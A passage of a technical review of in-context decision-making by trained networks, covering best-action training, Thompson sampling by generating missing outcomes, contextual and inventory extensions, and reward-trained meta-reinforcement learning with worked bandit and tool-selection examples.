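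Wang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration, but averaging the labels is also partly responsible. A seller who maximised expected revenue in the first round would charge about 1.17, which earns more on average than 1.5 (0.82 against 0.75). That price is also informative, because demand is 0.83 in one task and 0.57 in the other. Such a seller would at least begin to learn, though earlier pricing research found that pure exploitation can still settle on a wrong price.

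In their linear-bandit example, actions lie in the square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, and the reward is the first coordinate in one task and the second in the other. The labels are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the ideal model plays their average, (½, ½), in every round and loses half a point each time. Yet the action (1, 1) earns the maximum in both tasks without any exploration.

The pricing example also contradicts the paper's statement that the ideal predictor minimises the loss in use. The ideal predictor's squared error is 0.25 in every round. A model that charged 1 until it had identified the task would have an average error of 0.5 at first and almost none afterwards, so its average error over a long horizon would be lower. The ideal predictor is stable, meaning it is the best predictor for the histories it generates, but another model can generate histories that are easier to predict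 from. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that this gap between stable and optimal models can be arbitrarily large in performative prediction, and that a stable model can have the highest possible loss in use.

### Can imperfect training restore exploration?

None of the trained networks showed regret growing in proportion to time. Wang and colleagues suggest that a network behaves like the ideal predictor plus noise, and that the noise does the exploring. For k equally likely tasks, they bound the regret by a constant times

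Δ_exploit T + log k / Δ_explore,

apart from logarithms of T. Here Δ_exploit limits how much reward per round the network loses relative to the ideal predictor. Δ_explore is the least information, measured as a KL divergence, that each action yields for telling the true task from any other. The proof also assumes that the ideal predictor does well once the posterior is concentrated. Since the bound takes for granted that every action is informative, it shows what exploration would achieve without showing that training errors supply it.

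A follow-up paper, *OMGPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), analyzes a pricing problem with d market variables. Each price deviates from the posterior mean by a fixed multiple of T^(−1/4), up or down at random. Revenue is flat near its peak, so a deviation of this size reduces revenue by about 1/√T per round, or √T over T rounds. The resulting regret is of order d√T, which is the best possible rate in T.

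The deviations in this case are independent of the history and have the right size for the horizon. A trained network's errors may have neither property, because its output is a fixed function of the history. If a network in the two-task pricing example always charged 1.6 instead of 1.5, the expected demands under the two tasks would differ by only 0.08. After 100 rounds, the log odds of the true task would have risen by 0.32 on average, which would take a probability of 0.5 to about 0.58. The argument also implies that better training could reduce exploration and raise regret. But larger networks did consistently better in the follow-up's pricing tests.

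The good results in pricing have a simpler explanation. Market conditions changed every round in the experiments, so prices varied without deliberate exploration. Some task distributions also contain no trap. Wang and colleagues show in the follow-up that if demand is 1 − p in one task and 1 − 2p in the other, the ideal predictor's regret grows only as log T, because the two demands differ at every positive price.

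The linear-bandit experiment supports the noise argument better. The unknown coefficient vector is uniform on a circle, so the posterior median starts at the centre of the disc, where the expected reward is zero in every task. An exact ideal predictor would stay there and lose one point per round. The trained network beat LinUCB, so its errors must have moved it off the centre. A tiny error is enough, because at the experiment's noise level the next noisy reward typically shifts the median by more than the error itself. Training errors can therefore free a stuck model when the ideal rule amplifies them, but the pricing trap has no such amplification.

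### Comparison with UCB and Thompson sampling

On each of the four problems, the network had lower average regret over 100 rounds than every standard algorithm tested. Much of the advantage comes from the prior. When there were only 4 or 100 possible tasks, the network and the exact posterior rules both did far better than algorithms that started without knowing the tasks. The bandit version of Thompson sampling was also a weak baseline. Even with an apparent misprint in its formula corrected, it draws each arm's payoff with about 15 times the variance the noise justifies, so it explores too much.

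The network also outperformed the standard algorithms when they made a wrong assumption. They assumed that demand was linear in the market conditions, while the network had trained on both linear and squared demand. It did better on either kind alone and on a mixture. In the follow-up, it also handled demand that changed abruptly at an unknown time, after training on such changes. These results show the value of a broad prior, but only for kinds of demand included in training. Performance declined when Wang and colleagues moved the demand parameters out of the training range by half its width or more. Narrower ranges inside the training range did no harm, nor did moderate changes in noise.

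The rest of the network's advantage comes from exploiting early. UCB and Thompson sampling explore in ways that help over long horizons, and Wang and colleagues consider the network's greedier approach an advantage up to about 50 or 100 rounds. To run the network for longer, they gave it only the most recent 100 rounds as context. It kept its lead in stock ordering up to round 200, and in the follow-up it did so even when the shop could not see unmet demand. With a fixed window and noisy outcomes, however, its estimates eventually stop improving. Its regret would then keep growing in proportion to time, so an algorithm that uses the whole history, such as UCB in a bandit, should overtake it.

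## Predicting missing outcomes instead of actions

A network trained to output actions has to learn both how the task produces outcomes and how to choose among the arms. In the pricing trap, the network chose poorly even though it met its training objective exactly. *Posterior Sampling via Autoregressive Generation* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) separates the two jobs by training a model only to predict outcomes and using a fixed rule to turn its predictions into actions.

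Their running example is a news site that releases a batch of articles every day. The articles are the arms, each round brings a new user, and the outcome is whether the user clicks. These outcomes can be arranged in a table with a row for every article and a column for every user, where each entry records whether that user would click on that article. If the site could see the whole table, it would recommend the article whose row has the highest average. It is therefore uncertain about which article is best only because entries are missing.

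Thompson sampling usually represents the same uncertainty with a hidden payoff rate for each arm. The missing-data view has a practical advantage because entries of the table, unlike hidden rates, can be observed, so the designer can score a model's predictions of them with log loss.

### Completing the table

In training, the model receives an old article's headline and its first few outcomes, and predicts the next one. Its weights then stay fixed. For each new user, the algorithm works as follows:

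1. For every article, give the model the headline and the real outcomes so far.
2. Draw an outcome from the model's prediction, append it to the article's row, and predict again. Continue until the row is full.
3. Average the rewards in each row, real and imagined.
4. Recommend the article with the highest average. Keep the user's real response and discard the imagined ones.

Suppose the model is correct, and write o for an arm's observed outcomes and y_1, …, y_m for the missing ones. Step 2 produces a particular completion with probability

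p(y_1 | o) × p(y_2 | o, y_1) × … × p(y_m | o, y_1, …, y_{m−1}) = p(y_1, …, y_m | o).

The equality is the chain rule of probability, and its right-hand side is the posterior for the missing outcomes. Each completed row is therefore an exact posterior sample, and if the arms are independent, the completed table is too. Because the best arm is a function of the table, the best arm in a sampled table has the same distribution as the true best arm given the history, and playing it is Thompson sampling.

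In the two-arm bandit, the hidden payoff rate can be recovered from the model's imagined outcomes. After one success on arm 1, the ideal model predicts a payoff from that arm with probability 0.68. If the first imagined pull pays, the next prediction rises to 0.76, and if it fails, the prediction falls to 0.5. The probability-weighted average of these two predictions is still 0.68, as the martingale property requires, but each completion drifts towards one task or the other. About 80% of long completions end with arm 1 paying at a rate near 0.8, and the rest end near 0.2. These shares are the posterior probabilities of tasks A and B, although the model only predicts the next payoff.

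Drawing a row amounts to drawing a payoff rate only if the row is long. With T users and A arms, a row's average typically differs from the arm's long-run rate by order 1/√T. Zhang and colleagues show that the largest of these differences across all arms averages at most √(2 log A / T).

### Two coins with the same first prediction

Methods in several earlier papers simulate only the next payoff of each arm instead of completing all the missing outcomes. Zhang and colleagues object that a single simulated payoff mixes uncertainty about an arm's overall quality with the noise of one outcome, a confusion that Russo and colleagues also warn against. For example, suppose one coin is fair and another always lands on the same side, but nobody knows which side. Each coin's first flip is heads with probability 1/2, but only the second coin's first flip reveals the result of every later flip.

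Suppose heads pays 1, tails pays 0, and a third arm always pays 0.6. Over 100 rounds, a completed row for the fair coin averages more than 0.6 only about 2% of the time, so the algorithm rarely flips it. A completed row for the stuck coin is all heads or all tails. The algorithm therefore flips that coin with probability 1/2 in each round until the first flip, and then always makes the right choice.

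A rule that samples one imagined payoff per arm treats the two coins alike at first. It picks the fair coin whenever the imagined flip is heads. This happens in half of all rounds, however long the game lasts, so the rule loses 0.05 per round on average. A greedy rule compares a coin's expected payoff of 0.5 with the alternative's 0.6 and never picks either coin. If the stuck coin's hidden side is heads, the greedy rule loses 0.4 per round.

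Zhang and colleagues tested these rules on simulated ten-armed bandits with payoffs of 0 or 1. Each arm had two visible features, which determined a two-peaked distribution for its payoff rate. All the rules used the same network, trained on 2,500 arms, so they differed only in how they turned predictions into actions. One rule sampled a single payoff per arm from the network. It never stopped exploring, so its regret grew in proportion to time. Another rule averaged 500 sampled payoffs per arm but drew them independently, without feeding each one back into the network. Such an average is close to the predicted mean, so this rule was nearly greedy and explored too little. The rule that completed the rows one outcome at a time did best. In a separate comparison in the same setting, it came close to exact Thompson sampling with the true prior.

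Zhang and colleagues criticise *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, among other papers, for using one-step predictions. They add that the mistake does little harm in those papers' test problems because the rewards have almost no noise. Without noise, an arm gives the same reward every time, like the stuck coin.

Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, reach the same conclusion about one-step prediction and find that generating several steps improves later decisions. They also report that custom architectures can do much worse than an ordinary transformer in which each position attends only to earlier ones.

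### Bounding regret by prediction loss

The main theorem covers a model that is only approximately correct. Let ℓ(q) be the expected log loss of model q, summed over all T outcomes of one arm, and let p be the true distribution. With A arms and rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret per round is at most

√(A log A / (2T)) + √((A/2) × [ℓ(q) − ℓ(p)]).

The first term is a standard bound for exact Thompson sampling, which shrinks as the number of rounds grows. The second term comes from imperfect prediction. The difference ℓ(q) − ℓ(p) is the KL divergence between the true and modelled distributions of a whole row, so it is zero only for a perfect model.

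The proof treats the model as a simulator of bandit tasks:

1. Draw every outcome in the table before play begins. The regret of any rule then depends only on the table, the headlines and the rule's own random choices.
2. If two distributions have KL divergence K, the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most √(K/2). For real and simulated tables, K is A times the excess loss of one row. No decision rule can therefore do much worse in reality than in the simulator.
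3. In the simulator, the model is correct by definition, so the algorithm is exact Thompson sampling and the first term applies.

Lin and colleagues' bound for action labels contains a distribution ratio that can grow exponentially with the number of rounds. Predicting missing outcomes avoids this ratio because an arm's row has the same distribution whichever rule decides when to reveal its entries. A low loss on complete rows therefore carries over to any exploration rule.

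The bound is still small only if the predictions are extremely accurate. With 10 arms and 500 rounds, the first term is 0.15. For the second term to be as small, the total excess loss over 500 predictions must be below 0.005. By comparison, the unavoidable loss on 500 fair coin flips is 347. Even a harmless mismatch in the prior can push the second term above 1, the largest possible regret. If true payoff rates are roughly normal around 0.5 with standard deviation 0.1, a model that assumes a uniform prior has an excess loss of up to 0.88, which corresponds to a second term of 2.1. Yet Thompson sampling with a uniform prior would learn these rates without trouble.

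### Errors that more rounds do not correct

The penalty does not shrink with T, even though data usually overwhelm a mistaken prior. Zhang and colleagues prove that a lasting penalty is sometimes unavoidable. In their example, a safe arm gives a reward with probability 1/2, and a risky arm gives one with probability 3/4 or 1/4, each equally likely. The model wrongly assigns a probability of only 1/T² to the 3/4 case.

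With 500 rounds, that is one in 250,000. If the model were only forecasting, it would recover quickly, because about 23 outcomes from a good risky arm would bring the odds back to even. But when the model chooses the arms, it has only about a 0.2% chance of ever trying the risky one, so it almost never observes those outcomes. Whenever the risky arm is the good one, the algorithm loses 1/4 per round for the whole game. Averaged over 500 predictions, the excess loss on a risky arm is only about 0.01, so the problem could easily be missed in an ordinary validation score.

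Neglecting unpromising arms in this way is useful when the model is right. Zhang and colleagues show that when headlines are informative, the main term of the exact algorithm's regret bound depends on the number of articles with a reasonable chance of being best. With 1,000 articles and 10,000 users, the bound on regret per user is 0.59 without headlines and 0.23 if headlines leave only 50 plausible candidates on average.

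### Where order matters

A sequence is exchangeable if reordering its outcomes does not change its probability. Flips of a coin with an unknown bias are exchangeable but not independent, since early heads make later heads more likely. De Finetti showed in the 1930s that any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves like independent draws given some hidden quantity. This is why filling in a row's missing outcomes can replace sampling a payoff rate.

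Zhang and colleagues assume that the real outcomes of each arm are exchangeable. If an article has been shown only to users 2, 3 and 7, the model receives their responses as the first three entries of a row, which is valid only if it makes no difference which users they were. The theorem does not require the learned model to be exchangeable, because the excess loss already includes any resulting inconsistency in its predictions.

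When the model of the whole table is correct, the authors drop the assumption altogether. The algorithm can then draw missing entries in any order, conditioning on their positions, and the first term of the bound still holds when payoffs change over time. But the bound is relative to the best single arm over the whole period, which is a weak standard if the best article in the morning is stale by the evening.

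The theorem for learned models also assumes that arms are independent, so that feedback on one article is no evidence about another. The two-arm bandit violates this assumption because one arm is good exactly when the other is bad. After a success on arm 1, a model that completes each row separately would choose arm 1 with probability about 0.65, compared with 0.80 for true Thompson sampling. A model of the whole table could in principle use the dependence between arms, but the models in the experiments complete each row separately.

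### What the training data must contain

Best-action training needs the right answer for each training task and histories whose actions do not depend on hidden knowledge. Outcome training needs only long sequences of outcomes for many past arms drawn from the same distribution as the new ones. Because the arms are independent, every old article can be a separate training example, regardless of which other articles were available at the time.

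The training rows also contain no actions, so the model cannot learn to treat its own choices as evidence. This prevents the self-delusion that recorded actions can cause, but the choice of users can still bias the data. If an old system showed sports articles mainly to sports fans, the articles' recorded click rates overstate how often a random user would click. Zhang and colleagues list such confounding as an open problem.

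Complete rows are also rare in practice. When an arm has fewer than T recorded outcomes, the team fills the row by resampling the recorded ones with replacement. This treats the observed average as the arm's true rate. With 100 recorded outcomes and a true rate of 0.5, the observed average has a standard error of 0.05, so the model would learn a prior somewhat wider than the real one.

Zhang and colleagues trained nearly identical networks to predict either rewards or the best arm. Regret differed little with 2,500 training arms, but with 25, predicting rewards worked much better. They suggest that the best arm carries less information than the rewards, because it doesn't show by how much one arm beats another. The network that predicts rewards also has less to learn, since its program already compares the arms and treats them as independent, while the network that predicts the best arm must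 learn to do both from its data.

### Recommending news articles

The main experiment uses the Microsoft News Dataset, a public record of clicks. Removing articles shown fewer than 100 times left about 11,400, of which 9,122 were used for training and 2,280 for validation. Each test task consisted of ten validation articles, and the results are averages over 500 such tasks.

Three versions of the model predicted clicks. Two processed the headline with a fine-tuned version of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and the third used only the article's category, such as politics or sports. None processed the click history with a transformer. One of the headline models computed the parameters of a Beta prior from the headline, then updated its predictions with the exact formula for that prior. The other two models passed the number of past outcomes and their average to a small feed-forward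 network. The experiment therefore tests the decision method more than a transformer's ability to infer a click rate from raw outcomes.

The two headline models had lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling with a uniform prior that ignored headlines, and Thompson sampling with a linear model built on a network's headline-based forecast. The linear version performed poorly. The gain over the uniform prior was modest, but Zhang and colleagues think text can contribute more than this dataset shows.

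The gain may be smaller than it would be on a real site because the team shifted all click rates to centre them around 0.5, keeping their order. Moving a rate from 5% to 50% makes each response about five times as informative about the article's log odds, so feedback makes up for missing prior knowledge sooner. However, the team used the validation articles both to choose training settings and to measure regret, which may slightly favour the trained models.

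The evidence on uncertainty is clearer. For each of the 2,280 validation articles, the team generated many completions before any clicks and checked how often the resulting intervals contained the true click rate. All three models had the correct coverage, and the headline models had slightly narrower intervals. An ensemble of 50 networks, a common way to measure a network's uncertainty, covered the true rates far too rarely. Differences among its predictions reflect uncertainty about the average click rate of articles with a given headline, but the intervals need to account for how far a particular article may depart from that average.

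### The cost of long completions

An action model needs one pass through the network per decision. Filling in the missing outcomes for ten articles and 500 imagined users takes 5,000 predictions, and those within a row must be made one after another. Zhang and colleagues expect this to remain computationally demanding despite faster hardware. They suggest training a second network to imitate the finished algorithm, possibly by using the outcome model as a simulator for best-action training.

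The method saves computation by simulating only 500 users per article, however many are missing, and averaging only their outcomes. In the news task, this did about as well as completing the full table. Regret fell with more simulated users, but the improvement was negligible beyond a certain number.

The shortcut adds random noise to each average, with a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√m) for m imagined users. At m = 1, it is the one-step rule that explores forever. At m = 500, the noise is about 0.022. If two articles have click rates of 0.50 and 0.52, and the model knows both exactly, it would still recommend the worse one about 26% of the time, losing an average of 0.005 clicks per user. The regret therefore still grows in proportion to time, but very slowly. If the rates differ by 0.1, the model almost never recommends the worse article.

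Zhang and colleagues prove that errors in a long completion add up rather than multiply, even though each imagined outcome becomes input for the next. For any way of choosing arms, the KL divergence between the true posterior over tables and the distribution of generated tables is, on average, at most A times the excess loss of a row. A model may predict poorly after an implausible imagined outcome, but a low loss limits how often it generates one. The excess loss of a row is summed over all its predictions, so with a fixed error per prediction, the bound grows with the horizon.

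### Decisions that depend on the user

A site usually knows something about each visitor, and the best article differs between users. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to this case. The model now also uses the user's features to predict each outcome. The algorithm completes the table, fits a policy to it (a rule that maps user features to articles), and follows that policy for the current user.

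The designer chooses how to fit the policy, and may impose limits on resources or fairness. Regret is measured against the policy that the same procedure would produce from the true table. If ℓ now sums the loss over all arms, the regret per round is at most

√(A × H / (2T)) + √(2[ℓ(q) − ℓ(p)]).

H is the entropy of the fitted policy's choices for the T users, given the headlines and the users' features. It measures how uncertain the right decisions are before any feedback. A more flexible policy class can earn more reward but usually has a larger H, so it takes longer to learn. For two arms and a linear policy with d features, H grows at most in proportion to d log T.

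The theorem assumes that past actions and outcomes do not influence which users arrive, that the order of the user-outcome pairs does not matter, and that outcomes are independent across arms given the features. The algorithm must also know the distribution of user features. Zhang and colleagues consider this a mild requirement, because user records without responses are easy to collect. In the experiments, they went further and gave the algorithm the features of all 500 users in advance.

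The tests used ten arms and averaged results over 500 tasks. One test was fully synthetic. The other used real headlines and simulated clicks, with click probability depending on the headline's sentiment and formality, the user's features, and random coefficients for each article. The team trained on 20,000 headlines, chose settings using another 10,000, and tested on about 74,000 more.

In both settings, completion had clearly lower regret than LinUCB and linear Thompson sampling, neither of which had learned from earlier tasks. It also beat three rules that used the same trained model without completing the table. The first picked the article with the highest predicted reward, the second did the same but chose at random 10% of the time, and the third favoured higher predictions through a softmax. Models trained on fewer headlines had both higher prediction loss and higher regret, as the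 theorem suggests.

The benchmark, which uses the full true table, earned much more with a policy built from decision trees than with a logistic one. The algorithm gained only moderately from the same switch, so its regret against the benchmark was larger with decision trees.

### When the choice hides part of the outcome

A site can see whether a reader clicked on an article it showed, but a shop that sells out learns only that demand was at least as large as its stock. *In-Context Learning for Data-Driven Censored Inventory Control* (Mukherjee, Pham and colleagues, 2026) adapts completion to this problem, where the action is also a continuous quantity. For a day when the shop sold all 10 of its units, the model draws an imagined demand only from values above 10. Once every day has a demand, the shop orders the quantity that would have minimised its total cost over those days. If a missed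 sale costs three times as much as a leftover unit, that quantity is the 75th percentile of the completed demands.

Their model adds a small trainable output network to Chronos-2, a pretrained time-series transformer whose weights stay fixed. In simulations, it performed about as well as Thompson sampling and better than UCB-style rules and a rule that always orders what currently looks best. It was also less sensitive to a wrong prior than standard Thompson sampling. On real sales data, it did especially well when stockouts were frequent.

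Mukherjee and colleagues' regret bound again adds a penalty for imperfect completion to the regret of exact Thompson sampling, but here a good offline score is weaker evidence that the penalty is small. If the orders in the training records were always too small to show how high demand can go, a model can fit all the recorded sales and still predict the wrong demand above them. Linking the offline score to the penalty therefore requires further assumptions. In their simulations, models with a better offline fit did have lower regret.

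## Training on reward instead of action labels

Perfect training on best-action labels produces Thompson sampling, and so does completing missing outcomes with a perfect model. Thompson sampling's action probabilities are the same whether one round remains or a thousand, and they don't take into account how much each action would reveal. A designer who cares about total reward can train on total reward instead. The model acts in a newly drawn task for a fixed number of rounds, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of actions that led to more reward.

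### Why reward favours a different policy

For a policy π, a task distribution p(τ) and T rounds, the objective is

J(π) = Σ_τ p(τ) E[r_1 + … + r_T | τ, π].

The policy sees only the history, so the expected reward of an action is again an average over tasks, weighted by the posterior. Under log loss, the ideal model spreads probability across actions. Expected reward, however, is linear in the action probabilities, so moving probability from a worse action to a better one always increases the expected reward, and the ideal policy never needs to randomise. With one pull left after a success on arm 1 of the two-arm bandit, the ideal policy gets an average reward of 0.68, while Thompson sampling, which randomises, gets 0.608.

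With more pulls left, the player also has to consider what each action would teach. Let b be the posterior, r(b, a) the expected immediate reward of action a, and b′ the posterior after its outcome. The highest expected reward over n remaining pulls is

V_n(b) = max_a { r(b, a) + E[V_{n−1}(b′)] }, with V_0 = 0.

The second term includes the value of information. In the two-arm bandit, this term is the same for both arms, so pulling the likelier arm is optimal no matter how many pulls remain.

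Suppose there is also a third arm that always gives a reward of 0.65 and reveals the task. After the success on arm 1, arm 1 is still the best choice if one pull is left, but the third arm is better if two are left. Its expected reward is 0.03 lower than arm 1's, but the player then knows the task and expects 0.8 from the last pull, for a total of 1.45. The expected total is 1.41 for the best plan that starts with arm 1 and 1.27 for Thompson sampling, which never pulls the third arm.

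In *VariBAD*, Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) point out that computing the Bayes-optimal policy exactly is intractable for all but the smallest tasks, so posterior sampling is a common shortcut. They show how it is less efficient using a task where an agent looks for a hidden goal in part of a grid, in episodes of 15 steps. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells systematically, and from the second episode on it does as well as an agent that knows where the goal is. A posterior sampler picks one possible cell, takes the shortest route there, and picks another if the goal is elsewhere, so it often crosses cells it has already ruled out. It needs six episodes to reach the same level, while the VariBAD agent, which learns to estimate a posterior and trains its policy on reward, needs three.

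Reward training also avoids two difficulties with recorded histories. The model generates the data through its own actions, which cannot depend on hidden knowledge of the task, and the training histories resemble those it will encounter in use. However, the designer usually cannot supply the optimal actions as labels. Ortega and colleagues consider a Bayes-optimal policy far harder to learn than Thompson sampling, because the model must work out how much reward each action leads to if the best actions follow it. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that such agents may struggle when good exploration takes many steps and looks nothing like good exploitation.

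### Recurrent networks trained on reward

Two papers from November 2016 applied this approach to deep learning using recurrent networks, which carry information forward in an internal state instead of rereading the whole history as a transformer does. The argument above does not depend on the architecture.

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) fed the network its previous action and reward at every step. The network kept its internal state through several episodes of one task and lost it when the next task began. Because the objective was the total reward over all of those episodes, reward lost by exploring in the first episode could be made up in later ones.

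The table gives the average total reward in bandits with payoffs of 0 or 1 and payoff rates drawn uniformly. Thompson sampling had the correct prior. The Gittins index is a score for each arm, computed from that arm's results alone. Pulling the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal when the arms are independent and the game goes on forever with discounted rewards.

| Arms | Pulls | Gittins index | Thompson sampling | UCB | RL² |
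|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 85.2 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 405.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 463.7 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 438.9 |

Thompson sampling does worst where there are many arms and few pulls, because it keeps trying new arms when too few pulls remain to exploit them. The Gittins index is designed for endless games, and Duan and colleagues had to approximate it, so other methods can match or beat it in short games.

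With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² earned well below the reward of the Gittins index. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate histories generated with the Gittins index, and it then matched the index's reward. The network could therefore represent a better policy than reward training had found.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a similar network on bandits with two independent arms. It had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB but higher regret than the Gittins index. They also trained networks on pairs of arms whose payoff rates add up to 1, as in the two-arm bandit of this report. These networks exploited the link between the arms and performed about as well as the Gittins index. On independent arms, they did worse than the network trained on independent arms, as one would expect of a policy fitted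 to its prior.

Another of their experiments tested whether the network would give up immediate reward for information. One of ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. An eleventh arm gave a tenth of the best arm's number, so a reward of 0.2 meant that arm 2 was the best. Each game lasted five pulls. The eleventh arm gives 0.55 on average, while a random choice among the others gives 1.4. But pulling the eleventh arm first allows four pulls at 5, for an average total of 20.55, while trying the ten arms one by one earns an average total of 11. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then the best arm every time. Thompson sampling searched through the ten arms, even with the correct prior.

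### Comparing trained agents with exact optimal ones

While these experiments compared rewards, Mikulik and colleagues (2020) also compared what trained and Bayes-optimal agents keep in memory. They used ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, each lasting 20 steps, for which they could compute the optimal agent. They trained ten LSTMs on each task, using log loss for prediction and discounted reward for bandits.

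In the prediction tasks, they measured the KL divergence between the outputs of the trained and optimal agents. In the bandit tasks, they compared rewards, because several policies can be equally good. The trained agents were almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones by these measures, and repeated training runs converged to the same behaviour.

For the internal comparison, they treated each agent as a machine that updates a state after every input and computes its output from that state. An optimal player of a bandit with payoffs of 0 or 1 needs to remember only the number of successes and failures for each arm. The comparison had three steps:

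1. Give both agents the same history and record their states.
2. Train a small network to translate the states of one agent into those of the other.
3. Put the translated state into the second agent and check whether its output matches that of the first.

Mapping the LSTM's states to the optimal agent's states worked very well. Mapping in the other direction was less accurate, probably because the LSTM stores more information than it needs. For example, the optimal agent is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, but the LSTM may be in two different states, and no function can map one state to both.

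The successful direction, translating the LSTM's states into the optimal agent's, adds less to the behavioural result than it seems to. In the bandits, the states of even an untrained LSTM translated well, because a large random network keeps a nearly complete record of its inputs. An optimal player given the counts recovered from such a record will produce optimal output. The reverse direction, which inserts states into the LSTM, is a harder test of how the network computes. Some of the errors there may come from the procedure, which set the rest of the LSTM's state to average values.

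### State, update and decision rule

A Bayes-optimal player and a Thompson sampler can keep the same counts and still choose differently. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, build this distinction into their definition of a learner. A learner has a state s_t, an update U_t and a decision rule G_t. If x_0 is the initial prompt and x_t the result of action a_t, then

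s_1 = U_0(x_0), a_t ~ G_t(· | s_t), s_{t+1} = U_t(s_t, a_t, x_t).

For Thompson sampling, the state is the posterior, the update is Bayes' rule, and the decision rule G samples a task from the posterior and takes the best action for that task. The Bayes-optimal policy has the same state and update but a different G. The result x_t need not contain a reward, so the definition also covers an agent that runs a search or a test before giving an answer.

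Their main theorem concerns learners that run for a fixed number of turns H and choose from finitely many actions. Inputs and states must stay within bounds, and small changes in them may cause only proportionally small changes in the update and in the action scores, which a softmax turns into probabilities. For any ε > 0, some transformer then matches the learner's action probabilities after every possible history, to within a total variation distance of ε. (This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions.)

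The transformer has a workspace position for each turn and applies one block of layers H times, computing one state per pass, in order. In each pass, three attention heads bring the previous state, the last action and its result to the workspace, and a feed-forward network computes the new state. A final block turns the current state into action scores. When the state depends only on a sum over past turns, as with counts or the log odds of a simple Bayesian posterior, attention can add all the terms at once, and three blocks are enough for any H.

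If total reward lies between 0 and B, the transformer's expected reward differs from the learner's by at most BHε. This is because the two policies choose differently at some point with probability at most Hε, and when they do, their total rewards differ by at most B.

This theorem is more general than the constructions for particular bandit algorithms, but it gives less information about how large the network must be. The feed-forward parts have to compute the update and the decision, and may have to be enormous if the decision requires planning several steps ahead. The theorem also does not show that training finds suitable weights. Wu and colleagues tested whether it does by training transformers to imitate UCB, Q-learning and an exact planner. The average distance between the transformers' action probabilities and those of the algorithm they imitated was below 0.02 in each case.

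### A tool-selection task with a known best policy

The planner must identify a hidden target from four possibilities. It can call six tools. Each costs 1 or 2 and returns one of three results, with probabilities that depend on the target. The prompt lists these probabilities, the costs, a budget and a limit on the number of calls. A correct answer earns a reward of δ^C, where C is the total cost and δ is slightly below 1, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

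With ℓ calls and a budget of q left, the value of a posterior b is the larger of two quantities:

- answering now: the highest probability in b;
- calling the best affordable tool e: δ^(c_e) Σ_y p(y | e) V_{ℓ−1}(b_y, q − c_e), where c_e is its cost and b_y the posterior after result y.

A short-sighted alternative, the knowledge-gradient rule, uses the same posterior but values each call as if the agent had to answer right after it.

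A noise-free version shows how the two rules differ. The four targets are equally likely and form two groups of two. The budget is 3 units and δ is 0.98. One tool uses 2 units and identifies the group. Two specialists use 1 unit each, and each distinguishes the two targets in its own group but returns a random result for the other group. Any first call raises the chance of a correct immediate answer from 1/4 to 1/2, so the knowledge-gradient rule picks a specialist because it uses less of the budget. It then spends the remaining 2 units identifying the group, answers correctly 75% of the time, and earns 0.71 on average. The optimal policy identifies the group first, then calls the right specialist, and earns 0.94.

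### Similar posteriors, different decisions

Wu and colleagues trained one group of transformers on the final reward alone. They gave another group a reward after every step, equal to the increase in a measure of confidence in the answer, adjusted for cost. Each action got credit only for the reward from its own step.

They then collected 1,024 histories in which the optimal policy and the knowledge-gradient rule clearly favor different actions. Models trained on the final reward chose the optimal policy's action in 88.7% of them and the knowledge-gradient action in 8.1%. Models trained on step rewards chose these actions in 11.4% and 86.5%, respectively. Training on step rewards had still worked, since these models chose the action with the best step reward 95.7% of the time when there was a clear best one.

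The two groups tracked the evidence almost equally well. A linear readout of the network's internal state recovered the log odds of the targets with a normalised error of 0.021 for final-reward training and 0.024 for step-reward training. This shows that the state contains the log odds, but not that the model uses them. Reordering the evidence without changing the posterior barely affected either group's actions, which suggests that the model does use them.

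When the number of remaining calls rose from two to four and the evidence stayed the same, the final-reward models' action probabilities shifted by a total variation distance of 0.187, close to the optimal policy's 0.204. The step-reward models' probabilities shifted by 0.021. Only the final-reward models' choices reflected how useful more information would be for the remaining calls.

A model can therefore have an accurate posterior over the targets and still choose its tools short-sightedly, if that is what its training rewarded. Average reward does not clearly separate short-sighted choices from optimal ones either. On a sample of these tasks, the optimal policy earns 0.770 on average and the short-sighted knowledge-gradient rule earns 0.716.

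### When step rewards preserve the best decisions

Developers often use step rewards because a single reward at the end gives little guidance. According to Wu and colleagues, this is harmless when, after every history, each action that maximises the sum of future step rewards also maximises the expected final reward. This condition nearly restates what it guarantees, but it shows that the two rewards can differ in size as long as the same actions maximise both.

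Potential-based shaping is one established way to meet the condition. The designer chooses any bounded function Φ of the history, sets it to zero at the end of the task, and adds Φ(h_t) − Φ(h_{t−1}) to the reward at step t. The intermediate values cancel in the sum, so the total reward from history h onwards changes by −Φ(h) for every action, and the ranking of the actions stays the same. Models trained with such a reward chose the optimal action in 87.9% of the 1,024 histories, almost as often as models trained on the final reward alone.

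The team also varied how much credit an action receives for later rewards. Each step's reward was the cost-adjusted increase in the probability of the best answer, and they multiplied the reward from k steps later by γ^k. At γ = 0, the ideal policy is exactly the knowledge-gradient rule. At γ = 1, the increases add up to the final probability minus the initial one, so the ideal policy is Bayes-optimal. The second column of the table gives the share of the 1,024 histories that violate the condition.

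| γ | Violations | Optimal action chosen | Knowledge-gradient action chosen | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6.9% | 90.5% | 0.711 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 21.0% | 72.1% | 0.725 |
| 0.7 | 47% | 49.0% | 42.4% | 0.737 |
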